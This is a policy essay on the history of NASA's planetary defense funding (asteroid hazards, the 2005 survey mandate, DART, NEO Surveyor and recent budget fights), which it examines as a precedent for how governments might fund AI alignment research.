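# Planetary defense funding as a precedent for government spending on global catastrophe

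## Asteroid hazards, federal budgets and global public goods

Planetary defense is the work of finding and tracking near-Earth objects (NEOs) that could strike Earth, deflecting one if necessary, and preparing for an impact. NEOs are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's orbit. The *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) from the European Space Agency's NEO Coordination Centre lists 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids and 125 comets.

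The United States has paid for most of the search for dangerous asteroids. NASA spent about $4 million a year on planetary defense in the 2000s and now spends well over $100 million a year, although the protection covers every country, including those that pay nothing. Governments seldom spend money to guard against a worldwide disaster that nobody alive has seen. The case therefore interests people who want governments to fund research on preventing a possible global catastrophe caused by advanced AI.

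### The hazard by size

Diameter is the best single guide to how much damage an asteroid does, although its speed, its composition and where it hits also matter. Newberry (2021) explains this in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, a report for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford.

An asteroid roughly 20 meters across exploded without warning over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013, with the energy of about 30 Hiroshima bombs. The blast broke windows and injured more than 1,600 people. According to the National Academies' *Origins, Worlds, and Life* (2023), a review that recommends priorities for American planetary science, an asteroid of this size reaches Earth every 50 to 100 years. A larger one, 40 to 80 meters across, flattened 2,000 square kilometers of Siberian forest in 1908.

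An asteroid 140 meters across would cause regional destruction, which can mean several US states or a small country. The explosion would exceed 60 megatons, more than any nuclear device ever tested. The National Academies cite an average toll of over 10,000 deaths and injuries. That average includes impacts anywhere on Earth, even in empty ocean, so a strike near a large city would be far worse.

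An object 1 kilometer across could have global effects. Newberry uses a 1992 NASA estimate that an impactor of 1 to 10 kilometers might kill a quarter of the world's population, but calls it highly uncertain. The asteroid that struck Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula 66 million years ago was about 10 kilometers across and wiped out roughly three quarters of all species, including every dinosaur except the birds.

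| Diameter | Typical effect | Average time between impacts | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | Broken windows, injuries | 50 to 100 years | Very small |
| 140 m | Regional destruction | About 20,000 years | About 45% |
| 1 km | Global effects | About 640,000 years | About 95% |
| 10 km | Mass extinction | About 100 million years | Very probably all |

The two middle intervals come from *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a statistical model of the whole near-Earth population, which estimates that there are about 830 objects larger than 1 kilometer and 20,000 larger than 140 meters. The last column gives survey completeness, the share of the estimated objects above a given size that astronomers have found. The 95 percent figure appears in the National Science and Technology Council's *National Preparedness Strategy for Near-Earth Object Hazards and Planetary Defense* (2023), the White House's plan for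 the hazard, and the 45 percent figure is NASA's estimate for April 2025.

Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, calculated that an asteroid larger than 140 meters is more likely to hit the Earth than lightning is to strike a given person. This compares the chance of an impact anywhere on Earth with one person's chance of being struck by lightning, so it is of little use for estimating anyone's own chance of dying in an impact.

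### Why finding asteroids lowered the risk

For objects between 1 and 10 kilometers, Newberry puts the odds of an impact at about 1 in 5,000 in an average century. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), on which Newberry draws, gives 1 in 6,000, and the impact interval in *NEOMOD 3* implies about 1 in 6,400. For the next hundred years, however, the odds are about 1 in 120,000.

Nobody moved an asteroid to bring this about. The average-century figure rests on the long record of past impacts and takes no account of where any particular asteroid is now. But asteroids follow predictable paths. Once astronomers have measured an orbit well, they can calculate whether the object will meet the Earth in the coming century, and every large asteroid found so far will almost certainly miss. What remains is the risk from the ones nobody has found. If those make up 5 percent of the total, and are no more dangerous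 on average than the rest, then 5 percent of the original risk remains:

1/6,000 × 0.05 = 1/120,000

(Starting from 1 in 5,000, the same step gives 1 in 100,000. The difference does not affect what follows.) *10 things you should know about planetary defense*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, likewise equates finding 90 percent of the large asteroids with removing 90 percent of the risk that one hits without warning.

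The asteroid search was much like a clear medical scan, which cures nothing but gives the patient good reason to think disease less likely. If the search had instead found a large asteroid on a collision course, the estimated risk of impact would have risen to near certainty, and the benefit of the search would have been the years of warning.

The asteroid Apophis, which is larger than the Empire State Building, is one example. Astronomers could not at first rule out a collision in 2068. Radar measurements in March 2021 cut the uncertainty in its predicted position for 2029 from hundreds of kilometers to a few, which ruled out the remaining possible impacts (ESA NEO Coordination Centre, *Newsletter November 2026*, 2026), though the asteroid's path had not changed.

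The good news covers only the period for which astronomers can predict orbits, and the average impact rate over millions of years has not changed. That period may be long. Live Science's *'Planet killer' asteroids pose no threat to Earth* reports a study in which none of the known kilometer-wide asteroids was likely to hit within 1,000 years. The good news also doesn't extend to comets, which spend most of their time far from the Sun, where telescopes can hardly see them. Newberry thinks comets plausibly pose about as much risk over the next century as the undiscovered large asteroids do.

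### Detect, track, measure, deflect

Astronomers detect asteroids by looking for small objects that move against the background stars. They then track each one by looking again where a rough first orbit predicts it will be. NASA says it takes between a week and a month of observations to calculate a good orbit. Observatories around the world send the positions they measure to the Minor Planet Center, a shared database that NASA funds. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory uses the data to compute precise orbits and check them for possible impacts.

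Astronomers then need to measure the object, above all its size and mass. Visible-light telescopes do this poorly because a small, pale asteroid and a large, dark one can look equally bright. An infrared telescope measures the heat an asteroid gives off, which gives a much better estimate of its diameter. NASA is building one for this purpose, NEO Surveyor, and plans to launch it by 2028.

A small push can deflect an asteroid if it comes early enough. The Earth travels its own diameter in about seven minutes, so an asteroid on course to hit will miss if it reaches the crossing point seven minutes early or late. The simplest method is to crash a spacecraft into the asteroid. NASA tried this in September 2022 with the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), which hit Dimorphos, a 151-meter asteroid that orbits a larger one called Didymos. DART shortened Dimorphos's orbit around Didymos by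 around 33 minutes, a figure that is not directly comparable with the seven minutes above. A European spacecraft, Hera, reached the pair in November 2026, and its first images show a crater spanning the full width of Dimorphos, according to ESA's NEO Coordination Centre.

If the asteroid is large or the warning is short, a nuclear explosion near it may be the most effective option, though NASA regards this as a last resort. For a small asteroid, evacuating the impact area may be the sensible response. All of these responses depend on finding the asteroid first, so telescopes have priority.

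### How Congress orders work and pays for it

Congress sets what a federal agency may or must do in an authorization act and provides the money in a separate appropriations act. An authorization does not by itself provide any funding, as Saturno (2023) explains in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, a guide from Congress's research service. The House wrote this separation into its rules in 1837 and the Senate in 1850, after members had complained that long arguments over new policy were delaying the spending bills.

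Each year the president sends Congress a budget request drafted with the agencies, and Congress may appropriate as much more or less as it likes. For fiscal year 2026 the president requested $18.8 billion for NASA and Congress appropriated $24.4 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NASA Appropriations and Authorizations* (2026). The president proposed $1.89 billion for planetary science, the division that houses planetary defense, and it received $2.54 billion.

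Congress can authorize a program without appropriating money for it, or appropriate money without a current authorization. NASA's most recent authorization act set funding levels only through fiscal year 2023, and Congress has continued to fund the agency since. It can do this because the requirement to authorize first comes from each chamber's own rules, not the Constitution.

Congress can also pass a mandate, meaning a duty or goal set in law, without funding it. The George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, passed in 2005 as part of a NASA authorization act, gave the agency the goal of detecting 90 percent of near-Earth objects of 140 meters or more by 2020. Later appropriations acts did not have to fund that goal, and the National Academies report that NASA received too little money to finish on time. The NASA Office of Inspector General's 2025 audit, *NASA’s Implementation and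 Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy*, records that the agency missed the deadline and had found only about 45 percent of these objects nearly five years later.

Writing a dollar figure into the authorization would not have closed the gap. *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations*, a federal report, describes the figure as guidance to a future Congress. No rule requires Congress to appropriate at least the stated amount, though Saturno adds that House and Senate rules came to treat it as a limit on later appropriations.

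An agency that has a mandate without the money to carry it out can request more in the next budget or try to move some from its other work. A program is easier to defend if it has a budget line, a separately listed amount in the agency's budget, because members of Congress and the program's supporters can see a cut and contest it. Otherwise, the program depends on how much managers give it from a larger account, and outsiders may not notice when its share shrinks.

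### Public goods and free riding

Protection from asteroids is a global public good, meaning that no country can be excluded from it and one country's benefit does not reduce another's. A street lamp is a small-scale example. It lights the pavement equally for everyone who walks there, including residents who refuse to help pay for it. Benefiting from something that others pay for is called free riding, and if enough residents do it, there will be no money for the lamp.

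How serious the problem is depends on how separate efforts combine. *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015), an article in the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond's magazine *Econ Focus*, describes categories that the economist Jack Hirshleifer proposed in the early 1980s. Some goods depend on the total of everyone's efforts. Cutting greenhouse gases is the usual example, since one country's cuts achieve little if the rest continue to pollute.

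The supply of a best-shot good depends on the single most successful effort, so one provider can be enough. After a car crash, for example, only one bystander needs to call an ambulance. The supply of a weakest-link good depends on the least careful participant, so everyone must take part. The shared front door of an apartment building keeps burglars out only if every resident locks it.

Econ Focus classes asteroid defense as a best-shot public good, because one successful interception protects everybody. That is right for deflection but a little too simple for the search for asteroids, where telescopes in different places add to one another's coverage. In October 2026, for example, a 28-centimeter telescope in France discovered one of the closest-passing asteroids on record, and a survey telescope in South Africa found another notable one. Still, a single rich country can supply most of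 what the world needs, as the United States has done.

Theory alone would not have predicted with any confidence that one government would pay to protect everyone. A wealthy country is more likely to pay because it has a great deal to lose from an impact and can afford to act by itself, but it can also assume that another country will act. In experiments that Hirshleifer ran with Glenn Harrison, free riding could be even more pronounced for best-shot goods than for others, although people contributed more to every type than simple theory had predicted. The best-shot classification therefore shows that one government could pay for everyone, but explaining why one did requires historical evidence.

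### Alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including when those systems are more capable than people. Its published results resemble a catalog of asteroid orbits in that any developer in any country could use them. But each developer has to choose to apply them, and a single one that didn't might cause harm that reached everyone.

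Possible reasons the US government funded planetary defense include orders from Congress, the work's usefulness to NASA's other aims, frightening events such as Chelyabinsk combined with public support, and national self-interest. More than one may have mattered, and any of them might also lead to funding for alignment research, but they imply different strategies. If mandates produced the money, supporters of alignment research should seek a mandate. If the money came only once the work suited the responsible agency, they could win a mandate and still wait many years for funding.

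## What NASA has spent on planetary defense since 1998

Congress ordered NASA to survey asteroids in 2005, and an asteroid exploded over Chelyabinsk in 2013. The main evidence for whether either event led to more funding is when NASA's planetary defense spending rose.

The table gives amounts in millions of dollars by fiscal year. Fiscal year 2014, for example, ran from October 1, 2013 to September 30, 2014. The amounts are not adjusted for inflation, but this hardly affects the overall trend. American consumer prices rose by a little under 50% between 2008 and 2024, while the planetary defense budget grew about ninetyfold.

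| Fiscal year | Requested | Received | Share of NASA's budget | Spacecraft missions | Surveys and other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 0.02% | 0 | 3.3 |
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0.02% | 0 | 3.7 |
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 0.03% | 0 | 5.8 |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | 0.04% | 0 | 7.8 |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 0.11% | 0 | 20.4 |
| 2013 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 0.12% | 0 | 20.5 |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 0.23% | 0 | 40.5 |
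| 2015 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 0.22% | 0 | 40.0 |
| 2016 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.26% | 6.4 | 43.6 |
| 2017 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 0.31% | 16.1 | 43.9 |
| 2018 | 50.0 | 76.0 | 0.37% | 41.0 | 35.0 |
| 2019 | 150.0 | 157.0 | 0.73% | 98.0 | 59.0 |
| 2023 | – | 135.5 | 0.53% | 90.0 | 45.5 |
| 2024 | – | 296.7 | 1.19% | 255.7 | 41.0 |
| 2026 | 304.2 | At least 300.0 | At least 1.23% | 300.0 | – |

The figures up to 2019 come from Casey Dreier's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (2019). Dreier is chief of space policy at the Planetary Society, a membership organization that campaigns for planetary defense, but he took the numbers from federal budget documents. The article appeared four days before fiscal year 2019 ended, so its figure for that year is the amount Congress appropriated.

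The 2023 figures come from the NASA Office of Inspector General, and those for 2024 and the 2026 request come from NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025). The figure for the 2026 appropriation for NEO Surveyor, the infrared telescope, comes from *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026). The last three percentages are these amounts divided by NASA's total budget, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) puts at $25.4 billion for 2023.

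A dash means these sources give no separate amount. The table omits 2020 to 2022 because Dreier's numbers for those years were a House proposal and projections. It omits 2025 because NASA's summary divides that year's money only among the agency's main accounts.

### Surveys on $4 million a year

NASA had no sustained program to search for near-Earth objects until 1998, when it began Spaceguard, a survey for asteroids a kilometer or more across. It spent $3 million to $5 million a year on the survey for roughly the next 12 years. The money paid for observing time on ground-based telescopes.

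The 2005 mandate extended the search to objects over 140 meters, which are about 24 times as numerous as those over 1 kilometer and mostly far fainter. Yet for most of the next five years the search still received under $4 million a year, which Dreier notes was less than NASA spent on travel for its headquarters staff. In 2008 the search received about $1 of every $5,000 in NASA's budget.

The later growth sounds enormous because it started from so little. Dreier's figure of 4,000 percent refers to the rise from $3.7 million in 2009 to $157 million in 2019. That increase of $153 million was less than 1 percent of NASA's funding in 2019.

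### Two increases in the survey budget

In early 2010 the White House requested $20.8 million for planetary defense in fiscal year 2011, more than five times its request for the year before. NASA spent only $7.8 million that fiscal year, and most of the increase came in 2012, when the program received $20.4 million. Researchers who look only at spending would date the change more than a year and a half too late, and might attribute it to an event in 2011 when the White House had already proposed the increase.

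The budget doubled again in 2014, to $40.5 million, and this time the increase came in the year for which the White House had requested it. Every year from 2012 to 2016, the program received what the president requested, to the nearest $100,000.

On paper, the growth in those years began in the executive branch, but we can't tell from this who first wanted it. NASA helps draft the budget request, and members of Congress can press an agency for years before a new amount appears in one.

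The White House requested $50 million for the program in both 2017 and 2018, but Congress provided $60 million and then $76 million. By then Congress was already funding DART, the deflection test, which NASA did not formally propose until its 2019 budget request.

From 2008 to 2019, presidents requested a total of $454 million for the program, and it received $485 million. Extra money at the end of the period more than made up for a shortfall in 2011.

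### Two spacecraft

NASA's planetary defense budget passed $100 million because the agency was building spacecraft. The budget rose by $107 million between 2016 and 2019, and DART accounted for $92 million of the increase. The program received $233 million in 2018 and 2019 combined, nearly as much as in the previous ten years.

DART struck its target in September 2022, in the last week of the fiscal year. The NEO Surveyor telescope did not immediately take DART's place in the budget. In its 2023 budget request, NASA proposed delaying the telescope by two years, according to the SpacePolicyOnline article *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor*. The Inspector General records that the project had expected to need $174.2 million that year but received $90 million. Planetary defense as a whole received $135.5 million, 14 percent less than in 2019.

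Some of this dip is normal, because a mission costs most while engineers are building it, and a program with one large mission at a time will have an uneven budget. But the dip also came from a decision to give NEO Surveyor about half of what it needed, which delayed the telescope and made it more expensive. Funding recovered in 2024, when the program received $296.7 million, 86 percent of it for NEO Surveyor.

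Funding for surveys has hardly changed in the meantime. It was $40.5 million in 2014 and $41 million, including related research, in both 2024 and 2025. Consumer prices rose by about a third between 2014 and 2024, so the same money now buys roughly a quarter less.

Officials at two observatories told the Inspector General's auditors that overdue maintenance was hampering their work on near-Earth objects. One observatory needed to replace two old cameras. Other telescopes will probably have more follow-up work, because NEO Surveyor and the new Vera C. Rubin Observatory should find many more objects.

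The survey budget grew from under $6 million in 2010 to about $40 million in 2014 and has stayed near that level. Practically all the lasting growth since 2016 has gone to two spacecraft, DART and NEO Surveyor. The motive for increasing the survey budget may not explain the decision to build either spacecraft.

Planetary defense remains a small part of NASA's budget, at about $1 in every $84 in 2024, but its share of the planetary science division's budget rose from 4 percent in 2023 to 11 percent in 2024. That year it also overtook the budget line for Mars exploration, which received $255 million, although NASA listed another $310 million separately for a plan to bring Martian rocks back to Earth.

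The staff has not grown in the same way. In 2014 a single program executive ran the asteroid work, on a budget of about $40 million. NASA set up a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016, but in May 2025 only one full-time civil servant oversaw it, with help from a contractor. Since 2016 the office has averaged the equivalent of about 4.5 full-time employees, with the work done by seven or eight people who mostly work part-time.

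### The cuts proposed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the White House proposed the largest one-year cut in NASA's history. Planetary defense was one of the few parts of NASA science that it did not propose to cut, as the amounts in NASA's summary show (in millions of dollars):

| | 2024 | 2026 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of NASA | 24,877.0 | 18,809.1 | −24% |
| All NASA science | 7,325.4 | 3,907.6 | −47% |
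| Planetary science | 2,764.3 | 1,891.3 | −32% |
| Planetary defense | 296.7 | 304.2 | +3% |
| of which NEO Surveyor | 255.7 | 266.3 | +4% |
| of which surveys and other work | 41.0 | 38.0 | −7% |

The rest of the request makes it doubtful that the White House put a special value on protection from asteroids. The White House sought a much larger increase, 37 percent, for Dragonfly, a mission to Saturn's moon Titan that has nothing to do with planetary defense. It also proposed canceling OSIRIS-APEX, a spacecraft already in flight that could study the asteroid Apophis after its close pass by Earth in 2029. OSIRIS-APEX has scientific aims and is outside the planetary defense budget, but its findings would help anyone who later had to deflect an asteroid.

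NEO Surveyor and Dragonfly were both well into development. In its next request, the White House again kept funding science missions nearing launch: NEO Surveyor, Dragonfly and the Roman Space Telescope (Dreier, 2026, *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*). How close a mission was to launch seems to explain these choices better than its purpose does.

Congress rejected nearly all of the 2026 cuts. A House bill in the summer of 2025 matched the $266.3 million requested for NEO Surveyor, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU 2025). The final law provided $300 million for the mission and $20 million to keep OSIRIS-APEX going. In January 2026, the House passed it 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15, Kiraly reports. An earlier law had added $3.1 billion, mainly for human spaceflight, to NASA's regular $24.4 billion.

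Total planetary defense funding for 2026 is less certain. NASA had not published its 2026 spending plan as of April 20, 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026). If surveys and other work received the $38 million the White House requested, the total was about $338 million, or 1.4 percent of NASA's regular budget.

An agency might not spend its appropriation as Congress intended. A staff report by House Science Committee Democrats (2026) found that NASA's political appointees had told officials in 2025 to begin making the proposed cuts, months before Congress voted on them. Kiraly, however, found no sign in public data that the White House had withheld money from any science mission that year. The 2026 law requires NASA to spend at least the stated amount on each of its science divisions.

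Limits on NASA's overall budget can affect a mission even when nobody proposes to cut it. In 2023 Congress capped most discretionary spending, which it sets through yearly appropriations, for fiscal years 2024 and 2025. The Inspector General found that, as a result, NASA set aside no cost reserve for NEO Surveyor until 2025. By March 2025 the project's known risks exceeded its reserve, so any unforeseen technical problem could have delayed the launch.

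In April 2026 the White House again proposed cutting NASA's budget, by 23 percent to $18.8 billion for 2027, with a 26 percent cut to planetary science. The request mostly left out the missions it would end instead of listing them as canceled, so Dreier compared it line by line with earlier budgets and counted 53 science missions that would probably end.

The House Appropriations Committee responded on May 13 with a bill that would give NASA $24.4 billion. AGU (2026) reports that the bill includes $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor. Although this is $16 million less than in 2026, it is meant to keep the telescope's launch on schedule. The bill would also keep OSIRIS-APEX funded, according to The Planetary Society's *House Appropriators advance key NASA funding bill* (2026).

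On November 12, a Senate subcommittee proposed slightly more for NASA, $24.9 billion. Smith (2026), in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*, reports that this includes $7.4 billion for science, compared with $6 billion in the House bill, but gives no separate amount for planetary defense. Congress has not yet agreed on a final figure. A stopgap law is funding the government until December 11, 2026, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

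NASA also reorganized in 2026, merging or rearranging its main divisions and changing its budget structure. Smith reports that the changes came too late, and with too little detail, for the subcommittee to include them in its bill. Smith does not mention the planetary defense office. A later budget could move the program's budget line or merge it into a larger one, which would make future cuts harder to see.

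The largest projected drop in planetary defense funding is in NASA's own plans. In the projections published with the 2026 request, funding reaches $346.3 million in 2027 and then drops to $81 million in 2028, as NEO Surveyor's costs fall from $305.5 million to $37.1 million. By 2030 the total is $74 million, less than half of what the program received in 2019. These are only planning figures, for which NASA assumed that its total budget would stay near $18.8 billion. But they include no third spacecraft to follow DART and NEO Surveyor. In 2025 the Inspector General recommended that NASA prepare a detailed long-range plan for planetary defense.

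## The view that Congress's mandates produced the money

The simplest explanation for NASA's spending on planetary defense is that Congress ordered the work. Over three decades, Congress asked NASA to study the hazard, then to find the largest asteroids, and then to find the far more numerous smaller ones. Each request went beyond what NASA was already doing. Before Congress made the most demanding request, a senior NASA official testified that the agency should not take on the job as then proposed.

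This explanation fits the timing poorly. Funding rose years after Congress issued the mandates, and the first spacecraft NASA built for planetary defense was not the one it needed to meet its legal target.

### The first survey goal

In 1990 the House science committee used NASA's authorization bill for fiscal year 1991 to order two studies, one on how astronomers could find asteroids much faster and the other on how to deflect or destroy an asteroid on course for Earth. Morrison (1999), in *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown*, reproduces the committee's reasoning that a large impact was extremely unlikely, but the consequences would be so great that it was "only prudent" to prepare.

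The first study led to the Spaceguard Survey report of 1992, in which NASA proposed a network of six telescopes with 2.5-meter mirrors. The network would have cost about $50 million to build and $10 million to $15 million a year to run. It was never built, according to *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, a history by the NASA officials Landis, Johnson and Fast.

George Brown, a California Democrat who chaired the committee for years, kept pressing the issue. At a hearing in March 1993 he conceded that no asteroid had ever killed a friend, relative or constituent of anyone in Congress, but argued that oversight might still spur the executive branch to act. Morrison (2002) recalled in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* that the issue had very little support outside that committee.

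In 1994, after a comet hit Jupiter, the committee amended the House version of NASA's authorization bill to direct the agency to catalog within ten years, "to the extent practicable," every comet and asteroid over 1 kilometer wide whose orbit crosses Earth's. The House version was not law, but NASA set up the NEO Survey Working Group to write the plan. The group estimated that there were about 2,000 such objects and that astronomers had found only 7 percent of them.

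NASA adopted the goal on May 21, 1998, when Carl Pilcher, its witness at a House hearing, committed the agency to finding 90 percent of the objects over 1 kilometer within a decade. The subcommittee asked for an action plan and received one on June 9. By July 14 NASA had announced a program office to run the search, with the 90 percent goal as its focus (NASA (1998)).

It is unclear whether this goal counts as a mandate. Landis and his co-authors call it a congressional directive of 1998, while SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* (2025) dates the legislation to 1995. Even the astronomers who followed the matter most closely were unsure when the ten years had begun. In an exchange that SpaceRef published, Clark Chapman, another witness at the 1998 hearing, traced the commitment to Pilcher's testimony. If he is right, the goal was a promise NASA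 made to a committee, though a supporter of mandates could fairly reply that NASA would not have made it without eight years of pressure from the same committee.

NASA reached the goal at the end of 2010, about two years late. The search cost $3 million to $5 million a year, or $36 million to $60 million over 12 years, while ten years of the 1992 network would have cost $150 million to $200 million in 1990 dollars. NASA could not afford new telescopes, so the survey teams adapted old ones that astronomers were hardly using.

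The job also turned out to be smaller than expected. NASA's estimate of the number of objects over 1 kilometer fell from 2,000 in 1998 to about 1,000 by 2002, and the current figure is about 830. Finding 90 percent therefore meant finding about 750 objects instead of 1,800.

The 1998 goal succeeded in getting asteroids found, but it is poor evidence that mandates produce money, because the budget stayed almost flat the whole time.

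### The 2005 act

By October 2002 NASA was ahead of schedule, with more than 600 of the large asteroids found, and the House science committee wanted to know what should come next. Ed Weiler, who ran NASA's space science, testified that extending the search to smaller objects would be premature. He added that NASA should not take part in any extended search that used ground-based telescopes, because it was primarily an agency for missions in space. Joseph Burns, an astronomer at Cornell, disagreed, pointing to NASA's long experience with such telescopes.

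Congress overruled Weiler. Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, introduced a bill in 2004 that failed, and he reintroduced it in March 2005. According to the House Committee on Science's report on the bill, *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005), NASA would search for objects down to 100 meters across, and Congress would authorize $20 million for the work in each of fiscal years 2006 and 2007.

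The version that became law at the end of 2005 set the minimum size at 140 meters. According to the U.S. Code's *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey*, the goal was to find 90 percent of these objects within 15 years. The act also added a purpose to the law that governs NASA, declaring that the country's "general welfare and security" required the agency to detect and track near-Earth objects. This made it hard for NASA officials to argue that the search was not their agency's responsibility.

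The strongest point in favor of the mandate view is that Congress made the search one of NASA's legal duties even though NASA had told Congress that it did not want to extend the search yet.

Congress did not, however, provide the money. The committee had certified that its bill contained "no unfunded mandates," but in law that phrase covers only duties imposed on state, local and tribal governments and private companies. NASA's asteroid program did not receive $20 million in a single year until 2012.

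The act also required NASA to report on how it would carry out the survey. NASA replied in March 2007 with an analysis of the alternatives and said it could not start a new program within its budget. For each of the next three fiscal years, the president requested about $4 million.

A proper survey would have cost far more than the House bill had offered. In the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), a committee compared eight possible projects, including a half-meter infrared space telescope. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory estimated that such a telescope would cost $600 million to $650 million, while an independent contractor estimated $550 million to $1.8 billion. The committee had little confidence in these figures because most of the designs were still rough. But even the lowest estimate was nearly 150 times what NASA had spent on the asteroid search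 in 2009, and almost 14 times the $40 million in the House bill.

Without such a telescope, progress was slow. The share of objects over 140 meters that surveys had found rose from 24 percent in September 2014 to 45 percent in April 2025, or about 2 percentage points a year. At that pace NASA would reach 90 percent in about 2048. NASA's forecast without a space telescope is longer, at least 30 years, probably because the objects still missing are the hardest to see. Many are very dark or spend much of their time in the glare of the Sun.

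The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Assessing NASA's Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets* credits the 2005 act with a larger effect, saying that NASA had rapidly scaled up its search by 2014 in response to the mandate. The budget grew about tenfold between 2009 and 2014. But the White House did not request a large increase until early 2010, more than four years after the act became law, so something else must explain the timing. Dreier argues that the work had begun to serve another of NASA's aims.

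### NEO Surveyor

The best evidence for the mandate view is NEO Surveyor, the infrared telescope that now takes up most of the planetary defense budget. NASA requires it to find at least two-thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids over 140 meters within five years, and the goal is 90 percent within 12. (Potentially hazardous asteroids are those whose orbits pass especially close to Earth's.) The 140-meter threshold and the 90 percent goal match the 2005 act, and JPL's *NASA's Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* (2026) cites Congress's instruction as the background to the mission. It is hard to see why NASA would have chosen those two numbers without the act.

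For its first 13 years, though, the project had to compete for money on terms the act had not changed. Amy Mainzer, who still leads it, first proposed the telescope in 2006 under the name NEOCam. Her team entered it in NASA's Discovery program, a competition for relatively inexpensive missions to study the solar system. NASA turned it down that year and again in 2010.

NEOCam also lost the next round, which ended in January 2017, although NASA gave the team some money to keep developing it. Both winners were asteroid missions, one to a metal-rich asteroid and the other to a group of asteroids that share Jupiter's orbit. So NASA was willing to pay for asteroid research, but it chose missions to learn how the solar system formed over one to find out what might hit the Earth.

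The NASA Office of Inspector General attributes these losses to planetary defense being applied science, which serves a practical purpose. The three other offices in NASA's planetary science division do exploratory science, which aims at discovery for its own sake. A telescope that mainly adds to a list of known asteroids starts at a disadvantage in a competition that rewards new knowledge about the solar system, however useful the list may be.

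Scientists' attitudes made this worse. The Small Bodies Assessment Group, which advises NASA on asteroids and comets, attributed NEO Surveyor's difficulties to a belief among scientists that applied work was not valuable. The National Academies rank priorities for planetary science every ten years but did not include planetary defense until the 2023–2032 edition.

In July 2023, NASA's own policy office similarly concluded that planetary defense had lost out to prominent projects such as the Perseverance rover and the plan to bring Martian rocks to Earth. NASA never released the office's study because officials expected objections from the agency's leaders and its science directorate.

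People who work on planetary defense, or want more of it, have an interest in blaming bias when their proposals are rejected, and a proposal can also be rejected because of its cost or technical risk. But the National Academies, the advisory group and two offices inside NASA all make the same complaint, which makes it more credible.

In September 2019 NASA took the NEOCam telescope out of the competition. It renamed the project and moved it into the budget of its Planetary Defense Coordination Office, but kept the design and the team. The telescope still had to compete with other missions for the planetary science division's money, but it no longer had to beat them on scientific merit. The 2005 act surely helped, since it gave NASA a legal reason to build a telescope that had failed to win on scientific grounds. But the act was nearly 14 years old by then and had been just as binding each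 time NEOCam lost.

Having its own place in the budget did not guarantee the telescope enough money. In fiscal year 2021, NASA gave the project less than it had requested. A new authorization act, which became law in August 2022, required NASA to give the telescope priority and to report every year until it reached the 90 percent goal. In the fiscal year that began less than two months later, the project received about half of what it needed.

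NASA's estimates before and after that decision show how expensive the delay was:

| | Estimate in May 2021 | Commitment in November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Design, construction and launch | $640 million | $1,362 million |
| Whole mission | $896 million to $991 million | $1,595 million |
| Launch date | February to June 2026 | No later than June 2028 |

The Inspector General blames unstable funding for the increase. Costs might have risen somewhat anyway, because NASA made the first estimate before engineers had finished the preliminary design. But the delay clearly added to them. The project put off work on the spacecraft to concentrate on the riskier instrument, and then had to renegotiate two large contracts. That alone added $136 million, more than the $84 million the project had gone without in 2023.

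Since then the telescope has kept to its schedule. By September 2025 engineers in Utah were attaching it to its base frame, and in October 2026 the sunshade, the largest part of the spacecraft, was ready for inspection in Colorado (NASA's *NEO Surveyor's Sunshade Gets Inspected* (2026)). The sunshade keeps the telescope cold and carries 864 solar cells that supply about 2 kilowatts of power (Maglione's *Completato lo scudo solare del telescopio spaziale NEO Surveyor della NASA* (2026)). NASA plans to launch no earlier than September 2027, which would be months ahead of its formal deadline.

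Mainzer told a House hearing in May 2025 that the telescope would let NASA reach 90 percent within 10 to 12 years. If the telescope launches on time, NASA will meet the 2005 goal between late 2037 and late 2039, about 17 to 19 years after the deadline.

### Whether a mandate works slowly

A defender of the mandate view can accept all these delays and still argue that the 2005 act worked. Congress usually has to renew an appropriation every year, but a goal written into law stays until Congress changes it. As long as NASA falls short of that goal, auditors, scientists and members of Congress can point to a definite failure and ask what the agency plans to do about it.

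In 2014, the Inspector General's auditors found one full-time employee running the whole asteroid program, despite the size of the task Congress had set. They recommended that NASA create a formal program, and officials used the recommendation to justify setting up the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016. Three years later, that office took on NEOCam outside the science competitions. The auditors are describing their own influence and may overstate it, but the order of events fits the view that Congress's mandates produced the money.

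The auditors next intervened in September 2020, when they recommended that NASA work with Congress and request enough money to complete the 140-meter survey. NASA agreed, and the auditors note that it later committed funding to NEO Surveyor. But NASA had announced that it would build the telescope a year before the recommendation. At most, the audit helped the project keep its place in the budget, and it did not prevent the 2023 shortfall.

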